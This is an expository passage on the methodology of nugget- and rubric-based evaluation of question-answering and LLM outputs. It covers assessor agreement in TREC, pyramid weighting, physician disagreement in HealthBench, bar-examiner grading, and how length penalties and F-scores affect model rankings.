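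The 2003 pilot came close to testing whether assessors independently choose the same nuggets, since a second assessor wrote a new list for each of the 25 questions. But the second assessors could see the question author's definition and the systems' answers, so their lists weren't independent. Voorhees concluded that people agree well enough about the basic concepts in a definition to make recall worth computing. Voorhees based this on the systems ranking in nearly the same order under both sets of lists, not on a count of the nuggets the lists shared.

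In an older study from another field, *Generating Extractive Summaries of Scientific Paradigms* (2014), annotators separately listed two to eight main contributions of each paper in a set, working from abstracts or from sentences in which other papers cited the paper. The researchers then weighted each contribution by how often the annotators listed it and how high they ranked it. The annotation produced at most two complete sets of lists, and at least two of the three annotators also co-wrote the study.

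The most informative recent evidence comes from *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), in which seven specialists in oncology, virology and related fields appraised 24 papers on whether a virus resembling mouse mammary tumour virus causes breast cancer in people. Three of them read each paper and separately answered the same questions, some in free text. The researchers then scored the overlap between each pair of free-text answers from 0 to 4.

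The experts' answers shared key points but stressed different ones. They overlapped most when explaining why a paper was relevant, and least on two questions about methods: which factors most affected the strength of a study's findings, and what limitations the study had as evidence. Those two questions are the most like writing a rubric, because the expert has to decide what deserves a mention. The experts rarely contradicted one another on them, but they picked out different aspects of the paper, so their combined answer was fuller than any single expert's.

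Four language models, two from Google and two from OpenAI, answered the same questions. Each model overlapped with individual experts about as much as the experts did with one another, but the models overlapped much more among themselves. On the questions about methods, they also tended to omit the same things, such as any comment on whether the sample was large enough. An evaluator therefore learns less from agreement among lists drafted by three models than from the same agreement among three experts.

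Even three experts together left a good deal out. The researchers checked by hand the points in each model's answers that were missing from the combined expert answer. Across 75 answers, they found between 51 and 62 such points per model that the papers supported. They didn't establish how many of those points mattered.

GPT-5 scored the overlap, although it was also one of the four models under test. The researchers considered the risk of favouritism negligible because GPT-5 was comparing pairs of answers, not picking the better one, and they checked a sample of its scores. A harder problem here is that the study can't show whether an expert left a point out of a free-text answer because they judged it minor or because they didn't think of it.

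Some published figures look like agreement about what belongs on the list but only measure whether experts accept the items already there. Accepting a reasonable item is much easier than thinking of it unprompted. For *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark in finance and law, an independent expert read each finished rubric and marked every criterion "agree" or "disagree". The experts agreed with 93.9% of the criteria.

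*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) compares rubrics by how they rank clinical notes. On this measure, model-written rubrics agreed with individual clinicians' rubrics at least as well as the clinicians' rubrics agreed with one another. The researchers caution that two rubrics can rank notes identically while emphasising different things. For example, if the better notes are better in every respect, a rubric with only medication points and a rubric with only follow-up points would produce the same ranking.

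Lists with similar length and weighting can also differ in substance. Gerek and colleagues had a model write three rubrics for each coding task, and the three gave different scores. Yet the three sets had about the same average length and divided their weight among broad categories almost identically, with average shares differing by no more than 0.005.

### How much each point matters

Agreement about importance is much easier to study, because everyone can label the same list. In *Will Pyramids Built of Nuggets Topple Over?*, Lin and Demner-Fushman (2006) asked nine extra assessors, a mix of graduate students and volunteers from the question-answering field, to label every nugget on the lists from three years of TREC as vital or okay. The assessors saw only the questions and the lists, not documents or answers, and were told to make snap judgements. With the original NIST labels, this made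 ten opinions on each nugget.

Lin and Demner-Fushman then rescored all the systems' submissions, or runs, using each person's labels in turn.

| | TREC 2003 | TREC 2004 | TREC 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 50 | 64 | 75 |
| Runs | 54 | 63 | 72 |
| Average tau between one extra assessor's ranking and the official one | 0.896 | 0.920 | 0.884 |
| Lowest and highest of the nine | 0.873, 0.912 | 0.908, 0.933 | 0.841, 0.900 |

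At a tau of 0.9, replacing the official labels with somebody else's changes the order of about one pair of runs in twenty. Researchers in the field usually aim for 0.9, so this is respectable. Lin and Demner-Fushman were less satisfied, because they saw no reason to prefer the NIST assessor's opinion of a good definition to anyone else's.

The rankings remain stable even though people disagree a good deal about some lists. They agreed closely about AARP, an American seniors' organisation. The original assessor had called four nuggets vital: AARP is the largest seniors' organisation, its members must be at least 50, it has more than 30 million members, and it is the largest organisation whose members pay dues. The ten assessors together also called these four vital most often, and they called the other five nuggets vital far less often.

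Prince Edward's wedding, a topic from TREC 2006, went very differently. That year eight NIST assessors labelled the nuggets, and the primary assessor, who had written the list, labelled them a second time on a separate occasion. This gave nine sets of labels. Dang and Lin print them for six nuggets:

| Nugget | Primary assessor, first pass | Primary assessor, second pass | "Vital" labels out of nine | Pyramid weight |
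|---|---|---|---|---|
| They married in St George's Chapel, Windsor | vital | vital | 6 | 1.00 |
| The Queen made them Earl and Countess of Wessex | okay | okay | 4 | 0.67 |
| The couple had a long courtship | vital | okay | 3 | 0.50 |
| The Queen was delighted with the match | okay | okay | 3 | 0.50 |
| The marriages of Edward's siblings all ended in divorce | okay | okay | 2 | 0.33 |
| Edward arranged for William to look more cheerful in a photo | okay | okay | 0 | 0 |

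The only point of agreement across all nine sets is that the photo isn't essential. The task may partly explain this. Systems had already answered separate questions about the bride, the honeymoon and the guests, and this question asked for anything else of interest. With the obvious facts already covered, people had less to agree on.

The last column of the table is Lin and Demner-Fushman's proposal for dealing with such disagreement. A nugget's pyramid weight is the number of assessors who called it vital, divided by the highest number that any nugget on the same list received. If A is the set of nuggets in the answer, V the set of all nuggets on the list, and w a nugget's weight, recall becomes

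R = (sum of w over the nuggets in A) ÷ (sum of w over the nuggets in V)

The division by the highest number cancels out, so the raw counts give the same result. For the wedding they add up to 18.

An answer that mentions the courtship and the chapel has both of the nuggets that the primary assessor originally labeled vital, so its recall is 2/2, or 1.0. Under the pyramid, its recall is (3 + 6)/18, or 0.50. An answer that mentions the chapel and the title has only one of those vital nuggets, so its recall is 0.5 by the primary assessor's labels, but (6 + 4)/18, or 0.56, under the pyramid. The pyramid therefore ranks the second answer slightly ahead, although the first was well ahead by the primary assessor's labels.

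On the second pass, the primary assessor labeled the courtship okay instead of vital, which left the chapel as the only vital nugget. By those labels both answers have a recall of 1.0. The title answer's recall doubled from 0.5, even though the answer, the list and the assessor were the same. One changed label can't show how often assessors change their minds, but it can double a score when a list has so few vital nuggets.

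The pyramid makes these jumps smaller. Under the old labels, an answer with no vital nugget scored zero, whatever else it included. The only vital nugget for the F-16 fighter was that the first ones were built in 1974, so a full account of the aircraft without that date scored zero. In TREC 2003, 2004 and 2005, the median run scored zero on 22, 41 and 44 questions. Pyramids built from enough assessors' judgments reduced those counts to 17, 23 and 27. When NIST tried the method in 2006, each assessor spent a couple of hours on it, and Dang and Lin found statistically significant differences between 617 of the 1,711 pairs of runs, up from 557.

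Lin and Demner-Fushman also found that the ten-assessor pyramid agreed better with each individual's ranking (average tau between 0.927 and 0.941) than the official labels did. Some of this improvement was inevitable, since each individual had contributed a tenth of the pyramid. Most of the gain came from adding a second assessor, and further assessors made no significant difference. The number of zero scores kept falling until there were about five assessors, the number Lin and Demner-Fushman suggest.

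A pyramid score is hard to interpret as a literal measure of completeness, though. None of the nine sets of labels for the wedding has more than three vital nuggets. An answer with the courtship, the title and the chapel includes everything one assessor considered essential, yet its pyramid recall is 13/18, or 0.72. To reach 1.0, it would also have to include every nugget that anyone else called vital, even the siblings' divorces.

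The votes also have two weaknesses. First, the extra assessors could only label what was on the list, so they couldn't add points the first assessor had forgotten. Lin and Demner-Fushman accept this limitation in exchange for a quick procedure. Second, the nuggets were one person's working notes, which NIST never meant others to read. The AARP list, for example, has separate entries for receiving millions "for" and "from" product endorsements, and anyone else has to guess at the difference. Some of the measured disagreement is probably just confusion about what the notes meant.

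Medical benchmarks make the same division into essential and optional points, but tend to record less about any disagreement. In *K-QA* (Manes, Ronn and colleagues, 2024), six physicians discussed 1,589 statements from model answers to patients' questions until they reached consensus, labelling 892 "Must Have" and 697 "Nice to Have". Users of the benchmark can't tell from these labels which statements the physicians initially disagreed about, although discussion may well produce better labels than quick votes.

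In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), GPT-4o picked out the must-have statements for one set of questions, and a medical student independently labelled 293 of the same statements. The two agreed on 80.9% of them (kappa 0.554). Only one student took part, so we can't tell whether two students would have agreed more often.

### Weighting points or averaging readers

Dang and Lin also tried another way to combine several people's labels. They scored each answer once for each set of labels, using only the nuggets which that set marked as vital, and then averaged the scores. They did this with TREC's full score, which also penalises length, but recall alone is enough to show the difference. Here it is for three answers that all mention the chapel and add one other nugget:

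| The chapel, plus | Primary assessor, first pass | Pyramid | Average over nine sets of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| the courtship | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| the title | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| the Queen's delight | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.56 |

Each method gives a different answer the highest score. The answer with the Queen's delight scores highest in the last column because one assessor labeled only that nugget vital. Including it earns a perfect score on that assessor's set of labels, which adds one ninth to the average over nine sets. In the pyramid, the same label is only one of eighteen. Averaging therefore gives each set of labels equal weight, while the pyramid gives more weight to assessors who label more nuggets vital.

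The pyramid makes sense if some facts are important in themselves and the assessors' votes can be used to estimate how important. Averaging assumes only that different readers want different things, and the result is how well an answer would satisfy a typical member of this group. Dang and Lin note that a pyramid represents a "mythical average user" rather than an actual person. They still consider it useful in development, because it puts a value on each nugget, so a developer can see which ones are worth pursuing.

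In practice the choice rarely changed the results. Over the whole of TREC 2006, the Pearson correlation between the two kinds of score was 0.985 for single questions and 0.996 for runs, where 1 means the scores rise and fall exactly in step. Averaging does have one practical advantage, which is that an evaluator can go back to the separate scores and see that the title answer contained nothing vital by two of the nine sets of labels, and the courtship answer nothing vital by three. If a drug question comes from both patients and pharmacists, an evaluator would want to know that an answer served one group and failed the other, which a blended weight hides.

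Both methods measure a point's importance by how many people call it vital, so adding assessors helps only if they know enough to recognise what matters. Counting votes seems reasonable for interesting facts about a royal wedding, but it is much riskier for first aid. Most people wouldn't think to take off rings before the hand swells, so their votes would give that point a low weight.

### Whether the answer contains the point

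*Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2024) reports that the assessor who prepared each list of nuggets also judged the answers against it. The organisers wanted continuity, and nobody knows better than that assessor what a nugget was supposed to mean. But because only one person checked each answer, the results can't show whether a second assessor would have judged its coverage the same way.

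*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed a much larger dataset of 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians. For each judgement, a physician read a conversation with a model's response and marked one criterion as met or not met. The judgements covered 29,511 pairs of response and criterion, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of them.

The physicians agreed on more than three-quarters of cases, but much of that agreement would be expected by chance because they marked criteria as met 77% of the time. Two people who said "met" at that rate without reading anything would differ on 2 × 0.77 × 0.23, or about 35%, of cases. If every case had exactly two graders, as 94.1% did, the agreement corrected for chance would be 1 − 0.225/0.354, or roughly 0.36.

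Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences between physicians, such as some being stricter than others, accounted for only 2.4% of the variance in the labels, and differences between criteria for 15.8%. Neither explained the remaining 81.8%. Seven physicians were outliers, but removing their votes lowered the rate of disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points. No medical specialty stood out reliably from the others.

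Borgohain and Mariathas treat the 81.8% as noise in the physicians' judgement of particular cases, but their statistical model had no term for the response itself. The figure therefore also includes ordinary differences in quality, since some responses plainly met a criterion and others plainly failed it. Disagreement makes up less of the variance than the figure suggests. In a second, more direct analysis of what predicts a split between physicians, the criterion being applied explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation, depending on the method, so a handful of badly worded criteria can't be the main cause. Most splits seem to arise when it is unclear whether a particular response meets a particular criterion.

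Graders were more likely to split when a conversation was missing information. For some of the conversations, a separate group of physicians had recorded whether anything was uncertain and why. The graders split on 13.2% of cases where nothing was uncertain and 13.4% where the only uncertainty was in medicine itself, but on 28.0% where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous and a further question could have cleared it up.

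Physicians who know that the evidence is unsettled can agree that a response should admit it. But when somebody writes only "I've burned my hand", one physician may picture a small red patch and another a palm covered in blisters, and they will then judge "see a doctor if it gets worse" differently. Writing fuller questions should reduce this kind of disagreement, but it wouldn't remove most disagreement, since the uncertainty labels explained only 3.4% of the variation in splits. A benchmark of carefully completed questions would also be easier to grade but less like what people ask, because real users often leave details out.

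The study's main limitation is that it had only two graders per case. Nearly every split is therefore one against one, which makes it impossible to tell whether one grader's verdict was unusual or the profession is evenly divided. No physician graded the same case twice, so some of the apparent disagreement between people may be inconsistency within a person, like the primary assessor's second thoughts about the royal courtship. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined the same atypical breast biopsies agreed with their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

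HealthBench's criteria may also be harder to apply than most key points, such as whether an answer mentions cling film. Three language models classified about 70% of the requirements in these criteria as normative, meaning that the grader has to decide whether something was adequate or appropriate.

Experts disagree even about whether an answer states a plain fact. In *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026), experts in several medical fields judged whether an answer stated a given claim. Their agreement was 0.53 on Krippendorff's alpha, below the minimum of 0.80 that the researchers had set in advance. Alpha corrects for chance as kappa does but works with any number of judges, and it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Agreement was 0.75 on sepsis, 0.52 on cardiology and 0.20 on immunology, although the immunology figure comes from just 16 claims.

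Nearly complete answers may be the hardest to judge. In Rao and Callison-Burch's comparison of two model judges, agreement (kappa) was 0.65 on reports from the weakest of the three research systems and 0.40 on those from the strongest. A missing subject is easy to spot, but a good report touches on almost everything, so the judge must repeatedly decide whether a passing mention is enough. The judges also agreed less on the criteria with the lowest weight (0.48) than on those with higher weights (0.57 and 0.53). In three-quarters of their disagreements, the same judge marked the criterion as met, so much of the difference came from one model being more lenient.

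### One omission, three marks

The Thai bar examination offers a small, clear example of experts seeing the same gap in an answer and treating it in opposite ways. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three Bar Council-trained examiners graded the same 15 essay answers, and all three had the official grading regulation and a model answer. Under the regulation, an answer with the correct conclusion gets 0 to 1 out of 10 if the reasoning is unusable, 5 to 6 if it is acceptable and 7 to 8 if it is good.

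One question concerned a company's dealings with outsiders. According to the model answer, the decisive provision was Section 1023/1 of the Civil and Commercial Code, an exception that protects people who acted in good faith. Three candidates reached the correct conclusion without citing it.

| Answer | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Three leading language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 to 6 |
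| C2 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 to 7 |
| C3 | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 to 6 |

For answer C1, examiner A gave almost no credit because the citation was missing. Examiner B thought the exception was implicit in the candidate's discussion of good faith. Examiner C found the reasoning acceptable as it stood. The regulation doesn't cover the situation, so all three readings are compatible with it.

B's comment is about coverage, since B finds the point in the answer, described differently. A's is about importance, since A thinks the rest of the reasoning is worth very little without the citation. A single mark out of ten combines the two judgments, as essay marks generally do. A key-point rubric would separate them, but it wouldn't necessarily settle the dispute. If the criterion read "cites Section 1023/1", all three examiners would presumably mark it as not met. If it read "explains the good-faith exception",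 B would probably mark it as met. Whoever worded the criterion would have decided the dispute in advance, and the examiners might then agree almost perfectly. Judges can therefore agree closely when applying a rubric even if experts seriously disagree about what it should require.

The examiners' alpha was 0.36 over all 15 answers and 0.73 without the three contested ones. Akarajaradwong and colleagues conclude that examiners agree where the regulation is specific and disagree where it doesn't address the issue. This is plausible, but the numbers support it less strongly than they appear to. Removing the most disputed answers will always raise agreement, and with so few answers, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.36 runs from −0.09 to 0.71. Examiner A also scored a fourth answer to the same question much lower than the others did, giving it 0 when they gave it 4 and 3.

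Akarajaradwong and colleagues also had 26 language models grade the answers from the same materials. On the three contested answers, 22 models gave average marks of 5 or more, close to B and C, and three fell in between. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came near A's view, and only on two of the answers; it gave the third 5.5. Three leading models agreed with one another at an alpha of 0.77, twice the examiners' figure. As with the free-text answers about cancer papers, the models resembled one another more than the experts did.

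The higher figure is not evidence of better marking. Examiner A may be too strict, and one examiner is weak evidence of a school of thought. But evaluators usually choose a model judge for its agreement with a panel of people, and when the panel splits two to one, this favours a judge that sides with the majority. The scores then leave out the minority reading, and readers of the results cannot tell that it existed.

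### Why rankings hold when single scores don't

Despite this disagreement, changing the assessor often leaves the ranking of systems almost intact, in large part because each system's score is an average over many questions. If another assessor's labels would move the score of any one answer by about 0.2, sometimes up and sometimes down, most of these changes would cancel out over 75 questions. The system's average would move by only about 0.2/√75, or 0.02.

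The TREC 2006 data fit this account. The correlation between scores from the primary assessor's labels and scores from the pyramid was 0.987 for runs, each averaged over 75 questions, but 0.870 for single questions. AutoNuggetizer's rankings, which agreed well with human ones overall and poorly topic by topic, follow the same pattern. Something similar happens on a smaller scale within an answer. The medical experts who reached an alpha of only 0.53 on individual claims agreed better, at 0.74, on the share of claims that each answer covered. (The second figure is an intraclass correlation, a different measure, so the two aren't strictly comparable.)

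Rankings also don't show changes that affect every system alike. In the 2003 pilot, all eight systems scored higher on the second assessors' lists than on the question authors' lists, by 0.035 to 0.109.

Rankings also agree more easily when the systems' scores are far apart. In that pilot, the best system scored more than twice as high as the worst, and the only two systems that changed places had nearly equal scores. A high tau under those conditions gives little reassurance to someone choosing between two systems a point apart, because the relevant evidence comes mostly from pairs with similarly close scores.

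Sets of rubrics can perform equally well on average but differ on individual tasks. Gerek and colleagues' three sets separated working software fixes from broken ones about equally well overall, but they succeeded and failed on partly different tasks. The correlations between the sets' task-by-task performance were only between 0.58 and 0.74.

All of this assumes that the disagreements are roughly random, and some aren't. Examiner A marked down all three answers that lacked the citation. A system that habitually explains the law correctly without giving section numbers would lose many marks from A wherever a citation was decisive, but few from B or C. The examiners could easily disagree about whether it was better than a system that always cites, and a hundred more questions of the same kind wouldn't bring them closer to agreement.

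## Turning covered points into a score, and the price of length

Even if everyone agrees on the list and on which of its points each answer contains, someone still has to turn those judgments into a number. The simplest choice is recall, the share of the listed points that the answer covers. Extra text can raise this score but never lower it. A reply to the burned-hand question that pasted in a whole first-aid manual would cover all five points and score 1.0. A three-sentence reply covering the same five points would also score 1.0, although someone with a burned hand would much rather have the shorter one.

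The textbook remedy is to measure precision as well, the share of an answer's content that belongs there. This requires an assessor to count everything in the answer, and it isn't clear what to count. Answer B begins, "Run cool water over it for twenty minutes and take off any rings before it swells." One assessor might see two pieces of advice, and another might see four facts: use cool water, keep it running for twenty minutes, take off the rings, expect swelling. The sentence matches two listed points, so its precision is 2/2 by the first count and 2/4 by the second. Lin and Demner-Fushman report that assessors in a TREC pilot found it impossible to list all the nuggets in a system's answer, so the organisers measured the answer's length instead.

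### The TREC formula

The TREC F-score combines recall with this substitute for precision:

recall = vital nuggets in the answer ÷ vital nuggets on the list

allowance = 100 × (vital nuggets in the answer + okay nuggets in the answer)

precision = 1 if the answer fits within the allowance, otherwise allowance ÷ length

F = (β² + 1) × precision × recall ÷ (β² × precision + recall)

Length is the number of characters, excluding spaces. β is how many times as much weight recall gets as precision. NIST set it to 5 in 2003 and to 3 in 2004 and 2005. An okay nugget adds nothing to recall, but it adds 100 characters to the allowance, so a system can include one without lowering its score if the mention is short.

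The list for AARP, the American seniors' organisation, has four vital nuggets and five okay ones. Here is how the formula treats two invented answers, one brief and partial, the other full and wordy:

| | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Vital nuggets | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Okay nuggets | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Length in characters | 400 | 2,000 |
| Allowance | 400 | 900 |
| Recall | 0.50 | 1.00 |
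| Precision | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| F with β = 1 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| F with β = 3 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| F with β = 5 | 0.51 | 0.96 |

If recall and precision matter equally (β = 1), the short answer scores slightly higher. With either value of β that NIST used, the long one scores much higher. The two tie when β is about 1.1, so almost any preference for recall puts the long answer ahead. The right β depends on how much a reader minds reading extra text to find the facts, which can't be determined from the nuggets or the answers.

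The official settings penalized length very lightly. With β at 3, the long answer could grow to 9,000 characters, or roughly 1,800 words for nine facts, before its score fell to that of the short one. With β at 5, it could grow to 23,400 characters.

Length is also a poor way to detect errors. Answer B on burns has about 145 characters and matches four points, so its allowance would be 400 characters even if all five points were vital, and the advice to prick the blisters would not lower its score. Once an answer exceeds its allowance, a dangerous sentence lowers the score exactly as much as a useless one of the same length, or a correct and helpful one that matches nothing on the list.

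### When half the runs score zero

F is zero whenever recall is zero, which is why the median run scored zero on 22 questions in 2003, 41 in 2004 and 44 in 2005. Part of the reason is that some lists, like the one for the F-16, have very few vital nuggets. With only one vital nugget, recall can only be 0 or 1. Lin and Demner-Fushman point out that whether a system returns the passage containing that nugget is often a matter of luck, and that assessors' mistakes can also affect the score.

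But short lists can't be the whole explanation. Thirteen questions in 2003 had only one or two vital nuggets, as did 17 in 2004 and 21 in 2005. Even if the median was zero on all of these, at least 9, 24 and 23 other questions in those years had three or more vital nuggets, and at least half the runs found none of them. Many systems were probably just weak. Lin and Demner-Fushman give a similar explanation for the zeros that remained after they introduced pyramid weights, which give partial credit for less essential nuggets.

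The number of zeros also depended on whose labels the scorer used. With the nine extra assessors' labels, the 2004 count ranged from 29 to 49 questions, although the answers and nuggets were the same.

When half the runs score zero on a question, their scores don't show which came close and which returned pages of irrelevant text. Lin and Demner-Fushman also cite a warning from Voorhees that evaluations with many zeros will seem more stable than they are. Researchers test stability by changing the labels or the questions and measuring how far the scores move, and a score that is zero both times doesn't move at all. This may account for some of the reassuring agreement between assessors' rankings at TREC.

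### Limiting the length

Organisers can cap the length of answers instead of penalising it. The TREC 2024 RAG track limited answers to 400 words. AutoNuggetizer's 20 short nuggets come to 240 words at most, so a complete answer could fit with some space left for connecting them. Because every system has the same limit, recall is a reasonable measure of how well each one uses the space. But a cap doesn't reward a system for stopping early, so an answer that covers everything in 150 words scores the same as one that takes 400.

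*Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026) describes a track in which systems wrote reports from news articles in Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian. Each request came with a limit of either 2,000 or 10,000 characters, and the organisers cut off anything beyond it before scoring. Four of the thirteen teams averaged more than 2,000 characters on the short reports. One of them, DFKI, averaged 10,761, so truncation removed more than four-fifths of its text. The order of an answer therefore matters as well as its content, because a system that puts its main point last may lose it.

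The two length limits gave the organisers something close to an experiment. Their own baseline system averaged 1,319 characters under both, and an automatic grader gave it the same coverage each time, 0.498. It ranked second among all the runs on the short reports and 29th on the long ones, by a combined score for coverage and citation quality. It fell because other runs had used the extra room to cover more. One run from the team GenAIus, for example, went from 0.478 coverage to 0.644.

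Human assessors scored only the short reports, because reading the long ones would have cost too much. The automatic grader also gave much higher scores than the assessors, who gave the baseline a coverage of 0.227. But the same grader scored both lengths, so its higher scoring alone wouldn't explain the gain from longer reports.

### Measuring precision directly

RAGTIME replaces TREC's length allowance with a check on citations. Sentence support is the share of a report's sentences that are fully supported by every document they cite. Nugget coverage is the share of nuggets that the report mentions and backs with a citation. The main score, F1, is the TREC formula with β set to 1 and sentence support in place of precision.

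Ranking systems by F1 rather than coverage changes the order. The run with the highest coverage according to the assessors, 0.232, came eleventh of the 47 multilingual runs on F1 because just 31% of its sentences had proper support. The run with the highest F1 had almost the same coverage, 0.227, but 55% support.

However, support measures whether a sentence is trustworthy, not whether it is relevant. Suppose a report has ten sentences, six of them supported. Adding ten irrelevant but correctly cited sentences raises support from 6/10 to 16/20 and leaves coverage the same, so the padded report scores higher. Only the character limit prevents this. Of the 24,399 report sentences the assessors checked, 9,485 (about two in five) mentioned at least one nugget. Some of the rest would have been useful context or good points missing from the list, but F1 doesn't distinguish them from filler.

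In *Beyond Pointwise Scores*, Yu, Seedat and colleagues (2025) return to precision, the measure that TREC gave up on. In their method, DeCE, a model draws up criteria for each question from a reference answer. A judge then scores precision, which covers accuracy and relevance, separately from recall, the coverage of required concepts. Experts needed to revise only 11.95% of the model's criteria. On legal questions spanning several jurisdictions, DeCE's scores correlated at 0.78 with experts' judgements, compared with 0.35 for a model's single overall rating.

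That is a large improvement, but someone still has to choose β. According to *Thomson*, the 0.78 is for a combined score called F2, which uses the same formula with β set to 2 so that recall counts double, and the judgements came from four legal experts. The separate scores are probably more useful than the combined one, which applies the same weighting whatever a firm needs. Yu and colleagues found that general-purpose models tended to do better on recall and specialised models on precision, so a firm that wants a thorough first draft might choose a different model from one that wants a short, reliable memo.

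DeCE is also limited by its reference answer. If its precision criteria come from that answer, DeCE may penalize a system for including a correct and relevant point that the answer omits.

### Taking points off for errors

Penalties deal with errors more directly. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) gives HealthBench's scoring formula. Each criterion carries up to 10 points, positive or negative. An answer's score is the sum of the points for every criterion it meets, positive and negative, divided by the total positive points available. If the positive criteria for a conversation add up to 20 points, an answer that earns 15 of them but also meets a −8-point criterion scores (15 − 8)/20, or 0.35.

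Enough penalties can push a conversation's score below zero. The benchmark averages the scores over all conversations and reports a negative average as zero. This is a milder form of the problem TREC had. *MeditronFO* (2026), which evaluates medical versions of open models, reports a score of 0.0 for the small model Apertus-8B-Instruct on HealthBench Hard, a subset of difficult conversations. The model's true average was below zero, and a much worse model would also have scored 0.0.

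Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, use a harsher rule, under which an answer that makes any of the safety-critical errors on their list scores zero for that item. With a two-point penalty, the advice to prick the blisters lowered answer B's score from 0.8 to 0.4. This rule would lower it to zero, which seems about right for an infected hand. However, one mistaken verdict by the judge can also reduce an otherwise excellent answer's score to zero.

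Penalties do little to discourage long answers because, although each extra sentence is another chance to make a listed mistake, such mistakes are rare. On Zhao and colleagues' scenarios built from real laboratory reports, ten models triggered 4.5% of the available penalty points on average, while they earned only 16% of the points for clinical recommendations. A model with such scores can gain many more points than it risks losing by adding another suggestion. Padding that contains no listed error incurs no penalty.

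### What extra length is worth

Zhao and colleagues also directly tested how much length helps. They told two models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, to answer 406 clinical scenarios concisely, in their usual style, or in detail. The median answer grew from about 506 characters in the concise setting to 1,905 in the detailed setting for DeepSeek, and from 824 to 2,519 for Qwen. Both models' scores rose with length, even under a rule that can cancel a whole answer for one serious error.

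One way to correct for length is to divide the score by it. Zhao and colleagues chart such a figure, points per 2,000 characters, alongside the ordinary scores. It is reasonable to look at but would be a bad way to rank systems. A 40-character sentence containing one vital AARP nugget would have a recall of only 0.25, yet its recall per character would be five times that of the 400-character answer.

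OpenAI instead subtracts points for length at a fixed rate. Its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests of that model, explains that long answers have more opportunities to satisfy positive criteria, and that developers could use length to raise scores without improving the answers. OpenAI therefore ran several of its models at different verbosity settings and estimated how fast the score rose with length, assuming a linear relationship. It now removes that gain from the scores it reports.

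HealthBench Professional, whose conversations physicians wrote while testing a chat assistant for clinicians, adjusts scores for length. An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its score, and each additional 500 characters lowers it by 1.47 points out of 100, so an answer of 4,000 characters loses 5.9 points. Answers under 2,000 characters gain points at the same rate.

The table gives results for nine models. Eight are from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), and the ninth, GPT-6 Astra, is from a later card that OpenAI (2026) corrected in September. On the original HealthBench, the rate is 2.99 points.

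| Model | Professional: raw | adjusted | average length | HealthBench: raw | adjusted | average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 51.0 | 46.2 | 3,616 | 63.1 | 57.7 | 2,904 |
| GPT-5.1 | 48.0 | 39.6 | 4,863 | 64.2 | 50.9 | 4,222 |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.0 | 45.9 | 3,400 | 60.7 | 56.8 | 2,645 |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.9 | 48.1 | 3,308 | 55.7 | 54.0 | 2,275 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.2 | 51.8 | 3,818 | 58.4 | 56.5 | 2,313 |
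| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.1 | 60.5 | 3,228 | 55.6 | 57.0 | 1,764 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.4 | 57.7 | 3,618 | 58.7 | 57.0 | 2,285 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.8 | 55.7 | 3,389 | 55.4 | 55.8 | 1,930 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.2 | 64.7 | 3,185 | 56.9 | 58.3 | 1,760 |

On HealthBench Professional, the adjustment lowers every score but doesn't change the order of the nine models. On HealthBench, the adjusted ranking has almost no correlation with the raw one (tau = 0.03). GPT-5.1, which writes the longest answers, falls from first to last, and GPT-6 Astra rises from sixth to first.

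The difference comes from how far apart the models' raw scores are. On HealthBench Professional they span 20 points, too much for differences in length to overturn the ranking. On HealthBench they span only 9 points, the lengths vary more and the adjustment rate is twice as high, so the length adjustment decides which model ranks first. OpenAI thinks HealthBench is approaching a limit beyond which differences between leading models are mostly noise, and recommends the Professional version.

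The adjusted score is best read as an estimate of how a model would do if it wrote about 2,000 characters. The choice of 2,000 hardly matters, since moving it to 3,000 would raise every model's score by the same amount. The slope matters a great deal. It measures how quickly OpenAI's models gain rubric points as they write more. How much clinicians dislike reading the extra text is a separate quantity that would have to be measured in an experiment with them, and there is no reason for the two to be equal. The 5.9-point penalty for a 4,000-character answer is far too lenient if busy clinicians find such an answer nearly useless, and it may be too severe if they are happy to skim.

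The linear length adjustment also can't hold for answers of every length. It would give a blank answer a bonus of 5.9 points on HealthBench Professional and 12.0 on HealthBench. This doesn't distort the scores in the table, because real answers are nowhere near blank, but it is a reason to distrust the adjustment for very short answers.

### When an answer earns its length

When a model is told to write more and covers more of the physicians' criteria, some of the extra coverage is luck and some is useful information that the shorter answer lacked. The length adjustment removes both. This could be a serious mistake in medicine, where omitting a warning about a drug interaction, for example, can do great harm, and including it takes only a few lines.

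The defence of the adjustment is that longer answers can still raise a model's score if the extra text is better than average. GPT-5.5 Instant's answers on HealthBench Professional averaged 2,775 characters, 490 more than those of GPT-5.3 Instant. The adjustment deducted about 1.4 points for the extra length, but the raw score was 6.9 points higher, so the model still gained 5.5. GPT-5.6 Sol did even better against GPT-5.5, getting a higher raw score with shorter answers.

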